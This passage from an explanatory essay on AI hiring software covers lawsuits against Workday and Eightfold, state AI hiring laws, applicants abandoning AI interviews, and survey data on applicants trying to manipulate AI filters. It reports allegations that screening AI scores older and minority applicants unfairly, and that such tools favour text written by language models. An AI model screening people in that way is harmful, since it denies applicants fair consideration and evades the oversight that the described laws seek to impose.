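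This preliminary decision required a low standard of proof and only allowed applicants to receive a notice and choose whether to join. Workday objected that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, so the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

A group lawsuit also avoids a problem that defeats most individual applicants, who can rarely prove that they would have got the job, because the employer never saw them do it. Lin held that the injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so members who want the court to stop the practice do not have to show that they were qualified for each job. Those who want money may still have to prove their own losses later.

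The members were hard to find because applicants did not know which employers had switched the AI on. Their lawyers wanted to show people a list of Workday's customers so that they could pick out the employers they had applied to. Workday said this would be unfair to its customers, and the judge let it give an outside administrator a list of the customers using the AI features instead, according to HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel departments. KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* gives the deadline for joining as 7 March 2026.

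More than 15,000 people joined, roughly one for every 73,000 rejected applications. Many of those applications came from people who were under 40 or who applied dozens of times, so the share of eligible people who joined is higher than that. It is probably still tiny, even though joining required only a form. This supports premise 4, that few affected people contest the results.

Workday has tried to end the age claim by arguing that the federal age law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Lin rejected it in March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reports, but a higher court could still disagree with her.

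In June 2026 Lin also let the applicants sue under California's discrimination law, even though many of them live and applied for jobs in other states. They allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) of Duane Morris, a law firm that advises employers, explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin threw out a newly added claim about Asian American applicants, and another that treated Workday as an employer because it uses the tools to hire its own staff.

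None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. They settle who may sue, whom they may sue and under which laws.

### Workday's case and the missing data

The applicants now also want to bring a class action covering discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. People have to opt into the age collective, whereas a class normally includes everyone it describes unless they opt out. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026) that a hearing on the class is due in March 2027.

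On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse to certify the class and to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the filings, Workday argues that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine every job separately. Two different companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data, which makes it harder to treat them as one system with one effect. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. It has told HR Dive that its tools look only at job qualifications and that it tests them rigorously for bias.

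A low score does far more harm at an employer that never reads past the top 20 applicants than at one that ignores the scores. An applicant cannot blame the AI for her rejection if the employer never switched it on.

Workday's point about evidence is weaker than it looks, because the applicants have struggled to get any. Their expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and offered no opinion on what caused the rejections. In May 2026 another judge in the case ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes a second ruling the same day, that Workday did not have to produce its customers' records on applicants because it had no right to demand them.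 The applicants had asked some of those customers directly and been told to try Workday.

The applicants may therefore lose because nobody has compared the gap between older and younger people's pass rates at employers that used the AI with the gap at employers that did not. Workday cites similar stories from applicants to both kinds of employer, but those stories do not show that the rates were the same.

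The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027, almost six years after Mobley's first complaint. If Workday breaks up the collective, its members could still sue one at a time, as Mills notes, but each would face the same costs as the 52-year-old woman. If Workday fails, the threat of a large award gives every vendor of hiring software a reason to test for age bias. The threat to employers would be less direct, since Mobley has not sued any of them.

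### A right to see the score

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which does not require them to prove discrimination. Eightfold's software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" in a job. According to Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, the company adds information from public sources to what applicants submit and gives them no chance to see or correct the result. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people "team player" or "introvert" before a human reads the application.

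The Fair Credit Reporting Act dates from 1970, when American companies sold files on people's debts, drinking and marriages to lenders and employers. It applies to any company that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply reports about them to others. Reports on a person's character or personal characteristics count if someone uses them to decide on credit, insurance or employment.

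If the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies, an employer must warn an applicant before rejecting her because of a report, wait a reasonable time and then tell her the decision, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains. The warning comes with a copy of the report, and she can dispute any errors in it. A company that deliberately breaks the Act owes each person between $100 and $1,000, even if she cannot prove a loss. For 15,000 people, that would be $1.5 million to $15 million.

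Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026) contrasts this case, which is about process and transparency, with the Workday case, which is about discriminatory outcomes. A transparent process would have been enough for Carol. Her recruiter would have had to open the CV and compare the dates to find the mistake, but Carol would have spotted it at a glance and had every reason to look. Showing applicants what the software has recorded about them therefore adds oversight with little work for the employer, because the people with the most to lose do the checking. It works less well for the score itself, because Carol can prove that she did not leave her job in 2019 but can't prove that she deserves a 4 instead of a 2.

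In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It says it is not a reporting agency, because it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) takes a similar view and argues that courts should leave new rules for new tools to legislatures.

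The dispute depends largely on where the information comes from. If an employer's software reads only the CVs sent to that employer, its evaluations are more like a recruiter's notes than a credit file. If Eightfold combines those CVs with data from elsewhere and sells the evaluation, it is much more like a credit agency. Built In reports that the federal consumer finance regulator adopted that view in 2024 but withdrew its guidance the following year.

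### What three states require

Some states have begun to write the new rules themselves.

| State | What employers must tell people | Who is responsible for the software's bias |
|---|---|---|
| California | From January 2027, many businesses must give notice before software replaces a human decision or nearly does | Since October 2025, discrimination rules expressly cover automated systems, and employers must keep their data for four years |
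| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers must give notice that they use AI in hiring and other job decisions | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use postal codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits |
| Connecticut | From October 2027, employers must disclose a tool's purpose, trade name, data and assessment methods | Since October 2026, an employer cannot defend itself by saying that it used an automated tool |

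How much these rules help applicants depends on the details. California's notice requirement comes from its privacy regulations, which do not apply if someone with the authority to change the result really analyses the software's output. Illinois' statute requires notice to "an employee", so it is less clear from the wording whether it covers people who have only applied. Connecticut's law applies when a tool is a "substantial factor" in a decision, which, according to Mills, means that the tool meaningfully alters the outcome. That is broader than New York City's Local Law 144, because a score can alter the outcome without outweighing everything else.

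A notice that an employer uses AI helps people who want to avoid AI, but a rejected applicant who reads it still does not know what the software recorded about her or whether it treated people like her differently. The liability rules in Illinois and Connecticut may help her more, because they make it harder for an employer to blame its vendor. But someone still has to bring a case, and that requires evidence.

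### Walking away

Most people who dislike how an organisation treats them never sue. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, which means leaving (for instance, by buying from a competitor), and voice, which means complaining in the hope of changing something. An applicant has little voice because she does not belong to the organisation and rarely knows what went wrong, so exit should matter more.

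In Greenhouse's 2026 survey, 38% of respondents said they had abandoned an application because it involved an AI interview, and another 12% said they would. The most common reasons were a recorded video interview that AI scored with no human present (33%), an employer's failure to disclose how it would use AI (27%) and AI monitoring during the process (26%). Of those who completed an AI interview, 51% said they never heard back.

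The 38% includes anyone who has ever walked away, even a person who applied for 50 jobs and abandoned one. The share who leave any particular vacancy must be much smaller. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment in the Philippines, applicants refused to continue with the AI in only 5% of AI interviews. Only 19% of Greenhouse's respondents wanted less AI in hiring, while 46% wanted the option of a human interview.

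Whether exit hurts an employer depends on how many applicants it has left. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) cites figures from the recruiting firm Ashby, according to which recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. If applicants' abilities vary at random and the employer always finds the best of *n* people, that person is on average better than this share of all potential applicants:

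*n ÷ (n + 1)*

The best of 291 applicants is, on average, better than 99.7% of the pool they come from. If 38% of them withdrew, 180 would remain, and the best would still be better than 99.4%. The employer would not notice the difference, and would have fewer applications to read. But if a hospital has three applicants for a surgeon's post and one withdraws, the expected standing of the best falls from 75% to 67%.

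The loss is larger if the best people leave first. If the strongest 14 of the 291 withdrew, the best person remaining would be better than about 95% of potential applicants. This could well happen, because people with several offers can be choosy. Hirschman likewise argued that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would have been the most useful complainers. In the Philippine experiment, the applicants who chose the AI interviewer had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person.

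Even then, the employer has to link the loss to its software. An applicant who closes the browser during an AI interview leaves an unfinished form, which looks the same whether she objected to the AI or had to catch a train. If most employers use similar tools, she may also move to another employer that uses one, while someone who walked out of that employer's interview applies to the first. Hirschman described how competing firms can exchange dissatisfied customers in this way without any of them losing enough business to make it improve.

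Withdrawal is therefore unlikely to change how employers hire for jobs that attract hundreds of applicants, where screening software also saves the most time. It could change how they hire scarce specialists. An employer could easily test whether it is losing good applicants this way by offering a human interview to a random half of all applicants and comparing how many good ones stay in each half.

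### Trying to fool the software

Other applicants stay in the process and try to fool the software. *'Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters'* (Paoli, 2025) describes a 2025 Greenhouse survey in which 41% of American job seekers said they had put something in an application to manipulate AI filters, and more than half of the rest were considering it. Among hiring managers, 65% said they had caught applicants using AI deceptively.

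The 41% is hard to reconcile with the number of attempts found in applications. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Greenhouse had found attempts to trick AI in about 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of that year. Both figures could be right if the people who admitted it do it in about one application in 40. More likely, some respondents were thinking of ordinary tailoring, such as repeating words from the job advert, and some attempts went undetected.

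Using AI to write an application is much more common, and it is not necessarily dishonest. Three-quarters of the job seekers told Greenhouse that they use AI to polish their applications. They may be right to, since Xu and colleagues found that language models favour their own writing.

### Whether distrust feeds on itself

Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls the result an "AI doom loop". Applicants who distrust the filters send more applications and make misleading claims. Employers then trust applicants less and filter more strictly, which gives applicants more reason to distrust the filters. This account is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some of its four links than for others.

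Some evidence suggests that distrust leads people to apply for more jobs. HR Dive reports that 49% of American job seekers in the 2025 survey applied for more positions just to get past automated filters. But applying has also become much easier. A chatbot can write an application in a minute, so even people who trust employers will send more of them. Applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, and these figures cannot show how much of that rise came from distrust.

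Whatever the cause, the extra applications mostly cancel out. If 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and each applies for ten, each job gets an average of 100 applications. If each person applies for 29, the average rises to 290, but there are still only 100 jobs. Anyone who cuts back alone is less likely to get one, so applicants have little reason to cut back.

The link from deception to employers' suspicion is the best supported. In the same survey, 74% of hiring managers feared fraud more than they had a year earlier, and 91% had caught or suspected applicants misrepresenting themselves with AI. Some of these suspicions are surely wrong, because a nervous applicant reading from her own notes can look like someone reading an AI's script. Greenhouse sells hiring software, so it also gains when employers worry about fraud.

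The evidence that suspicion leads to more filtering is weaker. More than half of the recruiters and managers had handed most of their screening to AI or other software, but 68% of the managers were more involved in hiring than the year before, and 39% were holding more in-person interviews to check that applicants were genuine. Employers use software at the start of the process because of the volume of applications, and fear of fraud seems to bring people back at the end. A recruiter who spent five hours reading applications for each hire would have had three minutes per application in 2021 and would have about one minute now.

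Almost half of the job seekers in the 2025 survey said they had lost trust in hiring over the past year, and 42% of those, or about a fifth of everyone surveyed, blamed AI directly. The others who had lost trust may have been thinking of silence from employers, a weak job market or adverts for jobs that do not exist. Greenhouse's own data suggest that companies are not actively trying to fill about 18% to 22% of the jobs they post.

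An employer could test the loop properly by promising a random group of applicants that a person would read every application, keeping that promise, and checking whether the group sent fewer exaggerated applications than other applicants did. If it did, treating applicants better would also give the employer more accurate information about them.

Other people's deception also hurts honest applicants. Suppose Carol learns of the wrong date and phones the chain to say she never left her job. A recruiter who has caught three fake applicants that month has more reason to trust the software over her.
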